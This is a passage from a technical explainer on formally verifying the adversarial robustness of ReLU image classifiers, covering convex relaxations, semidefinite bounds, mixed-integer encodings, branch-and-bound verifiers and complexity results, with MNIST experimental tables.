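because x₂ cancels. The margin is therefore at least −0.5, which is better than −1.5 but still not a proof. The worst case in the relaxation includes x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where the triangles allow both neurons to output 1.5. The real network outputs 1 for each.

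A triangle overestimates h most at z = 0, by −ul/(u − l), and its area is −ul/2. Doubling the range of z in both directions doubles the largest error and quadruples the area. The ranges in each layer depend on the bounds for earlier layers, so loose bounds early in the network lead to larger triangles later. They can also make a neuron look unstable when no allowed image switches it, which adds an unnecessary triangle. The bounds therefore get worse with depth and with the number of unstable neurons.

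With a triangle for each unstable neuron and exact equations for the linear layers, finding the smallest margin becomes a linear program (LP), a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve exactly. But certifying one image takes one LP for each wrong digit, and computing the tightest ranges takes two more for each hidden neuron.

### Passing linear bounds backwards

CROWN and DeepPoly avoid the LP solver. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes the two methods as mathematically identical. Each keeps the triangle's upper line but replaces its two lower lines with one, h ≥ αz, where α is between 0 and 1. A common choice is α = 1 if u is larger than −l and α = 0 otherwise, because this minimizes the area between the upper and lower lines.

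Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, set out the calculation, which runs from the scores back to the pixels:

1. Write the margin against one wrong digit as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each unstable neuron's output with a line in z. Use the lower line if the output's weight in the sum is positive and the upper line if it is negative, so that the sum can only fall.
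3. Replace each z with the weighted sum of earlier outputs that defines it, and collect the terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only pixels remain.

The result is a linear function a·x + k that never exceeds the margin on any allowed image. Around an original image x₀, its smallest value within an ℓ∞ budget of ε is

a·x₀ − ε‖a‖₁ + k

If this is positive for all nine wrong digits, the image is safe. The formula is the FGSM calculation applied to a linear lower bound on the margin instead of a local linear approximation. For another norm, the dual norm of a replaces ‖a‖₁.

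In the example, h₁ and h₂ both have weight −1, so step 2 uses only the upper lines. The bound is 0.5 − x₁, whose minimum is again −0.5. When some weights are positive, a backward pass can give a worse bound than the LP because it uses only one lower line where the triangle has two. Any slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so Ferrari and colleagues adjust the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the bound. Computing the ranges l and u in each layer requires separate backward passes, so the running time grows with the square of the number of layers.

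Wong and Kolter arrived at much the same calculation through duality. Every minimization LP has a dual problem, and any permitted solution to the dual gives a lower bound on the minimum. Wong and Kolter construct a reasonable dual solution in a single backward pass instead of searching for the best one. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, showed that this pass also amounts to propagating linear bounds. Different choices of lower slopes turn it into CROWN or an older method called Fast-Lin.

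### The limit of single-neuron relaxations

A method that relaxes each ReLU separately, using only the range of that neuron's own input, cannot give a better bound than the LP with the full triangle relaxation and the tightest ranges. Salman and colleagues proved that solving the dual of this LP doesn't help, since its optimal value is the same. The dual of the original problem, where the ReLUs are not relaxed, has the same limit.

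They then computed this limit for real networks to see how far the faster methods fall short of it. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 machines and used more than 22 years of processor time. The table shows the results on MNIST for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The first three columns of results give the accuracy certified by Wong and Kolter's backward pass, by the best possible LP, and by Tjeng and colleagues' exact method with a one-hour time limit. The last column gives accuracy under PGD, which is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

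| Training | ε | Backward pass (%) | Best LP (%) | Exact method (%) | Under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 64.89 | 73.59 | 86.52 | 89.94 |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 0.61 | 2.05 | 5.96 | 46.63 |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 28.66 | 38.41 | 65.63 | 84.14 |
| With Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 81.68 | 82.76 | 85.55 | 86.61 |

On the adversarially trained network, the best LP certified about 10 percentage points more images than the backward pass. The exact method certified 27 points more than the LP, even though it ran out of time on many images. Most of the gap between the backward pass and the exact method therefore came from relaxing the neurons one at a time, and a better solver for the relaxed problem could not have closed that part.

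The last network, unlike the others, was trained to make the backward bound large, and the backward pass came within 4 points of its exact robust accuracy of 85.55 per cent. It has the same number of neurons as the others, so the limit does not make every network of a given size hard to certify, though it applies in full to networks trained without regard to the bound.

### What relaxations can express

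A network with loose bounds may compute the same function as another network that is easier to bound. Baader and colleagues asked which piecewise linear functions can be computed by a ReLU network whose bounds are exact on every box of inputs.

For functions of a single variable, tighter relaxations can give exact bounds for more functions. Interval bounds can be exact for any monotonic function, but not for some convex functions, such as |x|. DeepPoly's linear bounds and the triangle relaxation can both be exact for all convex functions, but the triangle relaxation is exact for exponentially more networks that compute the same function. Relaxations that treat several neurons jointly can be exact for every piecewise linear function of one variable.

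With two variables, even triangles fail on the larger of two numbers. The obvious network for it is

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y)

The network y + ReLU(x − y) computes the maximum of x and y. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation gives ReLU(x − y) ≤ (x − y + 1)/2, so the upper bound on the output is (x + y + 1)/2. This bound reaches 1.5, although the output never exceeds 1. Baader and colleagues proved that the triangle relaxation cannot give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes this function, whatever its size. Near some point where x = y, every neuron either switches exactly on the line x = y or does not switch at all. A network with a single ReLU can therefore replace the whole network in that area without loosening the triangle bounds, and even the bounds for this simpler network are not exact.

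The theorem rules out exact bounds, but approximate bounds can be arbitrarily close. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier proof that for any continuous function and any error above zero, some ReLU network has interval bounds correct to within that error. Such a network might be enormous, and the proof doesn't show that training would find it. The theorem about the maximum therefore cannot explain by itself why a particular digit network is hard to certify.

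*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the single-neuron limit by relaxing each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it, using the known range of every input to that sum. In the two-input example, this adds the constraints

h₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂

which hold because x₁ is never more than 1. Adding them gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2, so the margin is at least 0.5 and the network is safe. The triangle could not use these constraints because it only contained z₁ and z₂, not the separate inputs behind them.

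Other methods constrain several neurons at once. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that these have a limit too, even when they use the tightest possible convex set for each layer. In one of their examples, the first ReLU layer's outputs (u₁, u₂) can be (2, 0) or (0, 2) but not (1, 1), which lies halfway between them. Any convex set that contains the first two points must also contain the third. The later layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 for every input to the network but 0 at (1, 1). Scaling up the output weights can make the error arbitrarily large.

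The limit remains even when a relaxation covers several layers together. For any fixed fraction of the layers below 100%, Mao and colleagues can construct a network on which the relaxation's error is arbitrarily large. They insert layers that pass their inputs on unchanged, so that the relaxation never covers the network's two critical parts at once.

These networks are artificial, so we can infer little from the result about the size of the error on trained digit networks. Mao and colleagues also found that the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation has an advantage over the triangle relaxation, because every piecewise linear function can be written as some ReLU network that the tightest relaxation bounds exactly. Their general construction is no use as a verifier because it builds the exact answer into the network. For the maximum of several numbers, however, a simple network and a much weaker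 relaxation are enough.

Finding joint constraints for every neuron takes a lot of computation, so *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* uses them only for a small selected set of neurons and uses single-neuron bounds for the rest.

### Semidefinite bounds

Semidefinite relaxations account for interactions between neurons by keeping track of products. Three constraints describe a ReLU exactly:

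h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h(h − z) = 0

The last constraint forces h to equal either 0 or z. Similarly, (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0 keeps a pixel between l and u. The method replaces every product of two variables with an entry in a matrix P, which makes all the constraints linear in P. A matrix built from a single real image has rank one, but that condition isn't convex. The relaxation drops it and requires only that P be positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀPv ≥ 0 for every vector v. The resulting problem is a semidefinite program (SDP).

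For the two-input example, this relaxation gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The margin is then at least 0.08, which proves safety where triangles could not. But Salman and colleagues point out that triangles can give the tighter bound when a layer has only one neuron.

SDPs are also much slower to solve. For a digit network with 500 hidden neurons, P has 1,285 rows and columns, one for each of the 784 pixels, one for each neuron and one for the constant 1. It therefore has about 826,000 distinct entries. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (2026) notes that certification needs a separate SDP for every wrong class, so a single digit can require nine.

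### How the choice of bound changes the result

In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026) compared linear and semidefinite certificates on two MNIST networks, each with one hidden layer of 500 neurons. One network was trained with a semidefinite penalty that limits its slopes, and the other with Wong and Kolter's linear bound, which was also the linear certificate in the tests. The semidefinite certificate used a different relaxation from the penalty, so neither network was trained for it.

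| ε | Slope penalty: linear (%) | Slope penalty: SDP (%) | Slope penalty: under PGD (%) | Linear training: linear (%) | Linear training: under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 42 | 88 | 90 | 82 | 88 |
| 0.15 | 14 | 84 | 84 | 80 | 88 |
| 0.20 | 14 | 66 | 72 | 78 | 84 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 22 | 42 | 78 | 78 |

At ε = 0.1, PGD fooled the two networks about equally often, but the linear method certified 42 per cent of images on one and 82 per cent on the other. The SDP verifier certified 88 per cent on the first network, so most of the apparent difference in robustness came from the linear bound. At larger budgets, the network trained with the linear bound was more robust. At ε = 0.25, its certified accuracy was 78 per cent, while PGD reduced the other network's accuracy to 42 per cent.

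Computing a semidefinite programming (SDP) certificate on a six-core processor took about 35 minutes per wrong digit and an average of 329 minutes per image. At that rate, the 10,000 test images would take more than six years. Leaving out some of the SDP constraints cut the average to 152 minutes, and the method still certified 88 per cent of images at ε = 0.1. Leaving out more reduced the share to 42 per cent. A loosened SDP failed to certify one image of an 8 because it ruled out every wrong digit except 2, for which its lower bound on the margin was −0.04. The full SDP raised that bound to 0.18 and certified the image.

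Maleki and colleagues propose trying the linear certificate first and using the SDP only on images where it fails. Since each method is sound, an image is safe if either one certifies it. At ε = 0.1, this cascade certified 88 per cent of images on both networks. The time saved depends on how well the linear bound suits the network. The average time fell to 191 minutes per image on the network with the slope penalty and 59 minutes on the one trained with the linear bound. These averages equal 329 minutes multiplied by the share of images that the linear method left undecided, so they may have been calculated rather than timed separately.

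The SDP figures for at least one of the two networks are doubtful. The study reports the same SDP certified accuracy for both at every budget, and the same running times to a hundredth of a minute, which is unlikely for two different networks. The figures for the network with the slope penalty are safer to rely on, because the more detailed SDP experiments used that network. The study also doesn't state how many images it tested. All the certified and attack percentages are even numbers, as they would be with a sample of only 50, where each image would count for 2 percentage points.

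## Exact verification by splitting into cases

A triangle relaxation is loose only at unstable neurons. If each of them were fixed as on or off, the network would be a single linear function on the images that match those states, and a linear program (LP) would give the exact smallest margin against each wrong digit. A complete verifier therefore splits an unstable neuron into two cases: either its input is at most 0 and its output is 0, or its input is at least 0 and its output equals its input. Every allowed image falls into at least one case, so the digit is safe if the margin is positive in both.

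With k unstable neurons there can be up to 2ᵏ combinations. The 400-neuron network that Tjeng and colleagues verified averaged about 55 unstable neurons per image, and 2⁵⁵ is more than 10¹⁶. In practice a verifier visits very few of these combinations, because a relaxation can often settle a case while most of its neurons are still undecided.

### Three cases for the two-neuron network

The two-neuron example had inputs x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and a margin of 2.5 − h₁ − h₂. Triangles could show only that the margin is at least −0.5. Splitting on h₁ gives two cases:

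- If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0. The triangle for h₂ still guarantees h₂ ≤ 2, so the margin is at least 0.5 and this case is settled.
- If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, then h₁ = x₁ + x₂. With the triangle's upper line for h₂, the margin is at least 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, which falls to −0.5 at x₁ = x₂ = 1.

The negative bound is a false alarm. At x₁ = x₂ = 1 the triangle allows h₂ to be 1, but the real network outputs 0 there and has a margin of 0.5. The verifier therefore splits this case again, on h₂:

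- If x₁ ≤ x₂, then h₂ = 0 and the margin is 2.5 − x₁ − x₂, which is at least 0.5.
- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the margin is 2.5 − 2x₁, which is also at least 0.5.

Three cases now cover every input, instead of the four possible combinations, and the margin is at least 0.5 in each. The margin equals 0.5 at x₁ = x₂ = 1, so 0.5 is the exact minimum.

### A ReLU with a binary variable

Tjeng and colleagues left the splitting to a general-purpose solver for mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable neuron, with input z between l and u, gets a variable a that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Its output h then has to satisfy

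h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ua, h ≤ z − l(1 − a), a ∈ {0, 1}

If a = 0, the first and third constraints force h to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force h to equal z, and the first requires z ≥ 0. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly. Stable neurons need no binary variable.

If a may take any value from 0 to 1, the constraints describe the triangle relaxation. The two upper limits on h meet at a = (z − l)/(u − l), which gives the triangle's upper line, h = u(z − l)/(u − l). In the example, one solution of the relaxed problem has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and both binary variables at 0.75, which lets both neurons output 1.5. The solver uses fractional values like these to identify where it still has to split.

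To certify a digit, the solver must prove that no allowed image has a negative margin. It can also find the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. For the ℓ∞ norm, this takes one extra variable that is at least as large as the change to each pixel. For the ℓ2 norm, the objective becomes quadratic, which requires a more general solver.

The encoding is exact, but its relaxed form can be very loose for a neuron with many inputs because it uses only the range of their weighted sum. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* gives an example in which a neuron adds up n inputs, each between −γ and γ. If half the inputs are γ and half are −γ, the sum and the output are both 0, but the relaxed encoding allows an output of γn/2, which is 39.2 for 784 inputs and γ = 0.1.

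The tightest encoding with one binary variable per neuron closes this gap, but it has a constraint for every subset of a neuron's inputs, which means 2⁷⁸⁴ constraints for a neuron connected to every pixel. A solver can start with the ordinary encoding and add these constraints only when the current solution violates them. Finding the most violated constraint takes time proportional to the number of inputs. In the two-neuron example, these constraints include the joint ones that prove the margin of 0.5 without any split. In tests on small MNIST networks, adding a few rounds of them could shorten solving times by orders of magnitude.

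### Branch and bound

Branch and bound is the general procedure for working through the cases. For a digit network it runs as follows:

1. Use a relaxation to compute a lower bound on the margin over the case, which at the start is the whole set of allowed images.
2. If the bound is positive, close the case.
3. If not, take the image where the relaxation reached its minimum and run it through the real network. If the network misreads it, stop and report an adversarial example.
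4. Otherwise choose an unstable neuron, split the case in two and return to step 1 for each part.

The digit is safe once every case is closed. The search must end, because each split removes an unstable neuron and the LP is exact when none remain. Splitting one neuron can also narrow the ranges of others, so some become stable without being split.

The choice of which neuron to split can greatly affect the number of cases. *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) describes several rules in current use. The polarity rule favours neurons whose range is most evenly balanced around zero. This makes sense for the triangle relaxation because, among ranges of equal width, a balanced one gives the largest triangle. Another rule, BaBSR, estimates how much each split would improve the bound, and a third relies on the effects of earlier splits.

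Swisa and Katz trained a program by reinforcement learning to make the choice based on the current state of the search. It cut average verification time by 6 to 56 per cent compared with fixed rules. Their tests used small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, with many related questions about the same network, so the gain may not carry over to digit classifiers.

### Exact robust accuracy for MNIST networks

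Tjeng and colleagues applied their encoding to all 10,000 MNIST test digits. One of the networks they tested was a convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs that Wong and Kolter had trained with their linear bound. For ℓ∞ perturbations of up to ε = 0.1, the solver certified 95.62 per cent of the digits and found adversarial examples for the other 4.38 per cent, including the 1.89 per cent that the network misclassified unaltered. They reported that this was the first exact robust accuracy for an MNIST classifier at that perturbation size. The whole test set took about 10 hours on eight processor cores.

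The table shows all their MNIST results. "Vulnerable" is the share of images with a known adversarial example, and "not certified" is the share without a proof of safety. When the two are equal, the result is exact.

| ReLUs | Training | ε | Vulnerable, by PGD (%) | Vulnerable, by solver (%) | Not certified (%) | Not certified, earlier best (%) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
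| 400 | Adversarial | 0.1 | 9.03 | 9.74 | 9.74 | 15.41 | 3.69 |
| 500 | Semidefinite penalty | 0.1 | 11.51 | 14.36 | 30.81 | 34.77 | 312.43 |
| 4,804 | Adversarial | 0.1 | 4.10 | 4.21 | 7.21 | – | 135.74 |
| 4,804 | Linear bound | 0.1 | 4.11 | 4.38 | 4.38 | 5.82 | 3.52 |
| 4,804 | Linear bound | 0.2 | 9.54 | 10.68 | 10.68 | 17.50 | 7.32 |
| 4,804 | Linear bound | 0.3 | 22.70 | 25.79 | 25.79 | 35.03 | 5.13 |
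| 4,804 | Linear bound | 0.4 | 39.22 | 48.98 | 48.98 | 62.49 | 5.07 |
| 48,064 | Linear bound | 0.1 | 2.62 | 2.73 | 2.74 | 4.45 | 46.33 |
| 48,064 | Linear bound | 0.3 | 19.70 | 24.12 | 24.19 | 41.98 | 98.79 |

The solver found an adversarial example for every image that PGD had successfully attacked, and for others that PGD had missed. For the 4,804-ReLU networks trained with the linear bound, PGD missed 27 of the 438 vulnerable images at ε = 0.1 and 976 of 4,898, about a fifth, at ε = 0.4.

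PGD usually succeeded when an image's smallest adversarial change was well below the budget ε, and failed much more often when that change was close to ε. Tjeng and colleagues explain that PGD works only if gradient descent from its random starting point reaches an adversarial example, and fewer starting points do so when the adversarial examples lie near the edge of the permitted set. They point out that someone could exploit this by training a network so that as many images as possible have their smallest adversarial change just inside the budget, which would make the network look robust when tested with PGD.

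Exact distances also show how conservative the fast bounds can be. Tjeng and colleagues tested networks with two or three hidden layers of 20 neurons, none of them trained to suit the bounds. They computed the smallest ℓ∞ change that produced a chosen wrong digit, averaged over 100 images. The best lower bound from the incomplete methods they compared was less than half that distance. A network that withstands ε = 0.1 might therefore get a certificate only for 0.05.

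The solver is complete, but for the network with 500 neurons it ran out of time on 372 images that an earlier semidefinite method certified. Combining the two methods would reduce the share of images without a certificate from 30.81 to 27.09 per cent.

### Why some networks take longer

Two of the networks in the table have the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs, but at ε = 0.1 one took 3.5 seconds per image and the other took 136. Tjeng and colleagues counted the neurons they could not prove stable. They also counted how many of the nine wrong digits they could rule out from the score ranges alone, before any search.

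| ReLUs | Training | Unstable neurons | Wrong digits ruled out | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | Adversarial | 55 | 4.8 | 3.69 |
| 500 | Semidefinite penalty | 298 | 0 | 312.43 |
| 4,804 | Linear bound | 121 | 6.6 | 3.52 |
| 4,804 | Adversarial | 546 | 3.1 | 135.74 |
| 48,064 | Linear bound | 312 | 6.9 | 46.33 |

The network trained with the linear bound had 121 unstable neurons on average, against 546 for the adversarially trained one. In the largest network fewer than 1 per cent of the neurons were unstable, so it took less time to verify than a network a tenth of its size. The number of unstable neurons does not fully explain verification time. The network with 500 neurons had fewer unstable ones than the slower of the two 4,804-ReLU networks but took more than twice as long, and the solver had to consider all nine wrong digits for every image.

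An average time can also hide a few very difficult images. On the faster 4,804-ReLU network at ε = 0.1, the solver settled over 95 per cent of the images without any split, but the hardest needed 1,387 cases. On the network of 400 neurons, the median image also needed no split, but one image needed 103,481 cases.

Tjeng and colleagues also removed each of their three speed-ups in turn on the faster network:

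- They normally found each neuron's range with interval arithmetic and ran an LP only if the neuron still looked unstable. Using LPs from the start raised the average time from 3.5 to 7.8 seconds.
- They normally computed the ranges for the images within the budget. When they computed them for every possible image instead, the average rose to 58 seconds, even without counting an hour of preparation.
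- They normally used a neuron's actual limits l and u in the encoding. Replacing these with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, raised the average to 4,598 seconds, or about 77 minutes.

The last change looks minor, but it added time, most of it spent computing the ranges. Symmetric limits make each relaxation looser, and this probably accumulates from layer to layer. The choice of solver also affected the running time. With Gurobi, a commercial program, verification took 3.5 seconds per image and no image ran out of time. With the free solver GLPK, it took 36 seconds per image, and almost 4 per cent of the images remained undecided.

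Small changes to a network can make it much easier to verify. Many weights in the 500-neuron network were close to zero, so Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80 per cent in the hidden layer and 25 per cent in the output layer to exactly zero and scaled up the rest. The average verification time fell from 312 to 70 seconds, and the share of images without a certificate fell from 30.81 to 18.26 per cent. The error on clean digits rose from 4.18 to 4.22 per cent. The changed network was also slightly more vulnerable, with known adversarial examples for 15.03 per cent of images, up from 14.36.

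### From Reluplex to graphics processors

Some of the first complete verifiers came from automated reasoning. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017, extends the simplex method for linear programs to networks with ReLUs. It temporarily lets a neuron's input and output violate the ReLU constraint, then repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a neuron into two cases only when repeated repairs of that neuron fail. Swisa and Katz tested their learned splitting rule in Marabou, the successor to Reluplex.

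On the networks with layers of 20 neurons, Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact smallest ℓ∞ changes 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex did. They took the Reluplex times from another group's paper, so the hardware may have differed, but a hardware difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

A mixed-integer solver typically solves an LP for every case. Later verifiers instead bound each case with a CROWN-style backward pass. An untuned pass gives a weaker bound than the LP, so the search may need more cases. But the pass consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor (GPU) can bound many cases at once.

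α,β-CROWN tunes the slopes α of the lower lines and adds a second set of adjustable numbers, β, which let the backward pass take account of the splits. Suppose the pass gives a lower bound of 0.5 − x on the margin, with x between −1 and 1, in a case where the split neuron's input is x and must be at most 0. (The numbers are invented.) Ignoring the split, the bound falls to −0.5 at x = 1, which is outside the case. Adding βx with β ≥ 0 keeps the bound valid, because βx is never positive within the case. With β = 1 the bound becomes 0.5 for every x. The verifier adjusts β by gradient ascent along with α, so it needs no LP solver for this step.

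α,β-CROWN won the field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, in 2021, 2022 and 2023, as Bosman, Berger and colleagues note in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. Entrants had to fix their tools' settings before the organisers published the final problems. The tools ran on rented machines of equal cost, so a verifier that needs a GPU could compete fairly with one that runs on ordinary processors. In 2026 the organisers again ran all the tools themselves, on standard cloud hardware with settings from the tools' authors, according to Ladner and colleagues.

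### Digit problems that remain unsolved

A verifier that splits cases also has to decide which open case to examine next. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) proposed starting with the cases most likely to contain an adversarial example. Its verifier, Oliva, ranks cases by how far the bound is below zero and by how many neurons the search has already fixed, since a negative bound is less likely to be a false alarm when few neurons remain relaxed. One version always takes the highest-ranked case, while the other sometimes takes a lower-ranked one early in the search, in case the ranking is misleading.

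They tested both versions on two fully connected MNIST networks, with two and four hidden layers of 256 neurons. For each image, they looked for a budget between 0 and 16/255 at which a baseline verifier had to split at least once, which excluded the easiest problems. Each verifier had 1,000 seconds per problem. The table shows how many problems each one solved, either with a proof or an adversarial example.

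| Verifier | 512 neurons (of 100) | 1,024 neurons (of 78) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline branch and bound | 96 | 65 |
| α,β-CROWN | 87 | 44 |
| NeuralSAT | 99 | 54 |
| Oliva, highest-ranked first | 95 | 67 |
| Oliva, with random exploration | 99 | 53 |

Even the best verifier left 11 of the 78 problems on the larger network unsolved, although that network has only 1,024 neurons and the largest budget was 0.063. The figures for α,β-CROWN probably understate its ability, since the study describes an eight-core machine and mentions no GPU. Because of how Zhang and colleagues selected the problems, the table also does not show how often verifiers fail on ordinary test digits.

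The order of the cases matters most when the image is vulnerable, because the search can stop at the first adversarial example. For a safe image, the verifier must prove every case safe, whatever the order. Oliva was up to 25 times faster than the baseline on an MNIST problem, but the median speed-up was between 1.04 and 1.17. Zhang and colleagues argue that a different order should add little time even when it does not help, yet on one problem the version that always takes the highest-ranked branch was about 50 times slower than the baseline.

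### The smallest change for each digit

Robust accuracy at one value of ε does not show whether the safe images would withstand a slightly larger change. Bosman and colleagues therefore measured the largest ε at which each image was provably safe. They took 12 fully connected MNIST networks with ordinary training and the first 100 images from each of the training and test sets, leaving out images that a network misclassified. For each remaining image, they searched among 200 values of ε from 0.001 to 0.399, checking each value they tried with a complete verifier.

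The search covered 2,301 combinations of image and network. On the training images, it took about 12 verification questions and 3.5 hours of processor time per combination, with a limit of one hour per question. In 61 of the 2,301, timeouts or other failures left a wider gap than usual between the largest perturbation budget proved safe and the smallest with a known adversarial example.

The ranking of the networks depended on ε. At ε = 0.012, a common choice in verification tests, the network *net* was safe on all the training images it classified correctly, while *relu_4_1024* was safe on 93 per cent. At ε = 0.04, *net* was safe on 49 per cent and *relu_4_1024* on 66 per cent. A choice between them based on robust accuracy at a single ε would therefore mostly reflect which ε was used.

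For 11 of the 12 networks, the results were consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithms of the safe budgets follow a bell curve. If that holds in general, researchers could use a modest sample of exact results to estimate how many other digits a network would classify safely at any budget. The evidence is limited because a statistical test on at most 100 images per set can easily miss a departure from this distribution. Most of the adversarially trained networks in the same study did not fit it. Adversarial training usually raised the safe budgets, but it also generally increased the computation needed to find them.

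Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference in the distribution of safe budgets between training and test images. A digit that needed only a small change to fool one network sometimes needed a larger change to fool another. The rank correlation between networks averaged 0.55 on the training images and 0.39 on the test images, where 1 would mean that two networks ranked the digits identically. Some digits may be inherently easier to turn into others, but much of an image's vulnerability depends on the network.

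### Verifying several digits together

Most verifiers analyse each image from scratch, although a network may process two handwritten 3s in much the same way. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* introduces BaVerLy, which extends the encoding by Tjeng and colleagues to small groups of images that show the same digit and activate similar sets of neurons. BaVerLy computes ranges for each image separately up to a chosen layer, then analyses the rest of the network for the whole group at once. If the solver finds a possible adversarial example, BaVerLy identifies the image it belongs to, checks that image on its own and continues with the others.

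Joining the images at the pixel level does not work nearly as well, because a box around several digits also contains many images that are not close to any of them. In a test with 100 images of the digit 0, it proved at most two safe in 10 hours. In 1.4 hours, BaVerLy settled all 98 that the network had classified correctly.

On groups of 100 images of the same digit, BaVerLy was 2.3 times as fast on average as verifying one image at a time, and up to 4.1 times as fast. The table shows the times for the first 100 test images, which show different digits and so include fewer similar pairs. All four networks were adversarially trained.

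| Network | ReLUs | ε | Certified, of images read correctly | One at a time (hours) | BaVerLy (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 5 layers | 500 | 0.03 | 84 of 92 | 11.7 | 4.9 |
| Fully connected, 6 layers | 600 | 0.03 | 80 of 92 | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Smaller convolutional | 3,604 | 0.1 | 69 of 88 | 27.9 | 19.3 |
| Larger convolutional | 5,704 | 0.03 | 98 of 100 | 32.0 | 12.0 |

On the smaller convolutional network, an incomplete method certified 56 of the 88 images as safe, and exact verification certified 13 more. But verifying the images one at a time took an average of 19 minutes per correctly classified image, on a server with 128 cores and a recent version of Gurobi. Tjeng and colleagues had needed 3.5 seconds per image at the same budget for a larger network trained with the linear bound. Faster solvers and shared work have reduced the time exact verification takes,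 but how a network was trained can still change that time more than a hundredfold.

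## How the number of inputs raises the cost of verification

The digit networks compared so far all have 784 inputs, one per pixel, so the number of inputs cannot explain why some took a hundred times longer to verify than others. It may matter more in comparisons with other kinds of network. Researchers often test verifiers on networks for aircraft collision avoidance, which have only five inputs.

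Extra inputs can increase the computation needed for verification in three ways. They allow a network to divide its input space into more linear regions. They multiply the number of pieces produced when a verifier splits the set of allowed images. They also widen the range of each neuron's input, which makes more neurons unstable.

### Counting linear regions

In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches between off and on where its weighted sum is zero. With two inputs this boundary is a line, with three it is a plane, and with more it is a hyperplane. These boundaries divide the input space into regions, and the network is linear on each one. A verifier could in principle solve a linear program in every region and keep the smallest margin it finds.

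Three neurons have 2³ = 8 on-off combinations, but three lines cut a flat sheet into at most 7 regions, so with two inputs at least one combination never occurs. Three planes in space can produce all 8. In general, N neurons with d inputs produce at most

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, d)

regions, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the N neurons. Ferlez, Khedr and Shoukry (2021), in *Fast BATLLNN*, note that for a fixed number of inputs this sum grows like Nᵈ/d!, which is slower than exponential growth in N. For a hidden layer of 200 neurons the formula gives:

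| Inputs | Largest possible number of regions |
|---|---|
| 2 | 20,101 |
| 5 | 2.6 × 10⁹ |
| 25 | 5 × 10³¹ |
| 100 | 8.5 × 10⁵⁹ |
| 200 | 2²⁰⁰, or 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |
| 784 | 2²⁰⁰, or 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |

With 200 neurons in the first layer, the maximum number of on-off combinations stops growing at 200 inputs, because every combination can then occur. Later layers do not change this, because they depend on the image only through the 200 sums that the first layer computes. A digit enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels therefore has the same maximum as an ordinary 28 × 28 one.

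Only the boundaries that pass through the allowed set matter for a certificate, so N can count only the unstable neurons. If a network has a single hidden layer with 55 unstable neurons, the allowed set contains at most 3.8 million regions with 5 inputs, but could contain 2⁵⁵ (about 3.6 × 10¹⁶) with 55 or more inputs.

### What the hardness proofs establish

A verifier that avoids listing the regions might be much faster, but there are strong reasons to doubt that one exists for every network. Katz and colleagues, who introduced the verifier Reluplex in 2017, proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, a result that Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, give as their reason for comparing verifiers by experiment. The term combines two properties:

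- The search for an adversarial example is in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Here it only has to run the altered image through the network.
- The search is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. A polynomial-time method is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists for NP-hard problems.

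NP-hardness alone does not show that the inputs are to blame, because the usual proofs let the number of inputs grow along with the rest of the network. With few inputs, listing the regions may be affordable. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, give the running time as about

n^((ℓ−1)d)

times a polynomial in the length of the network's description. Here n is the number of hidden neurons and ℓ is the number of layers including the output, so a network with one hidden layer has ℓ = 2. For any fixed ℓ and d this is polynomial, but d is in the exponent. Doubling the neurons in a single hidden layer multiplies the estimate by 32 with 5 inputs and by 34 million with 25.

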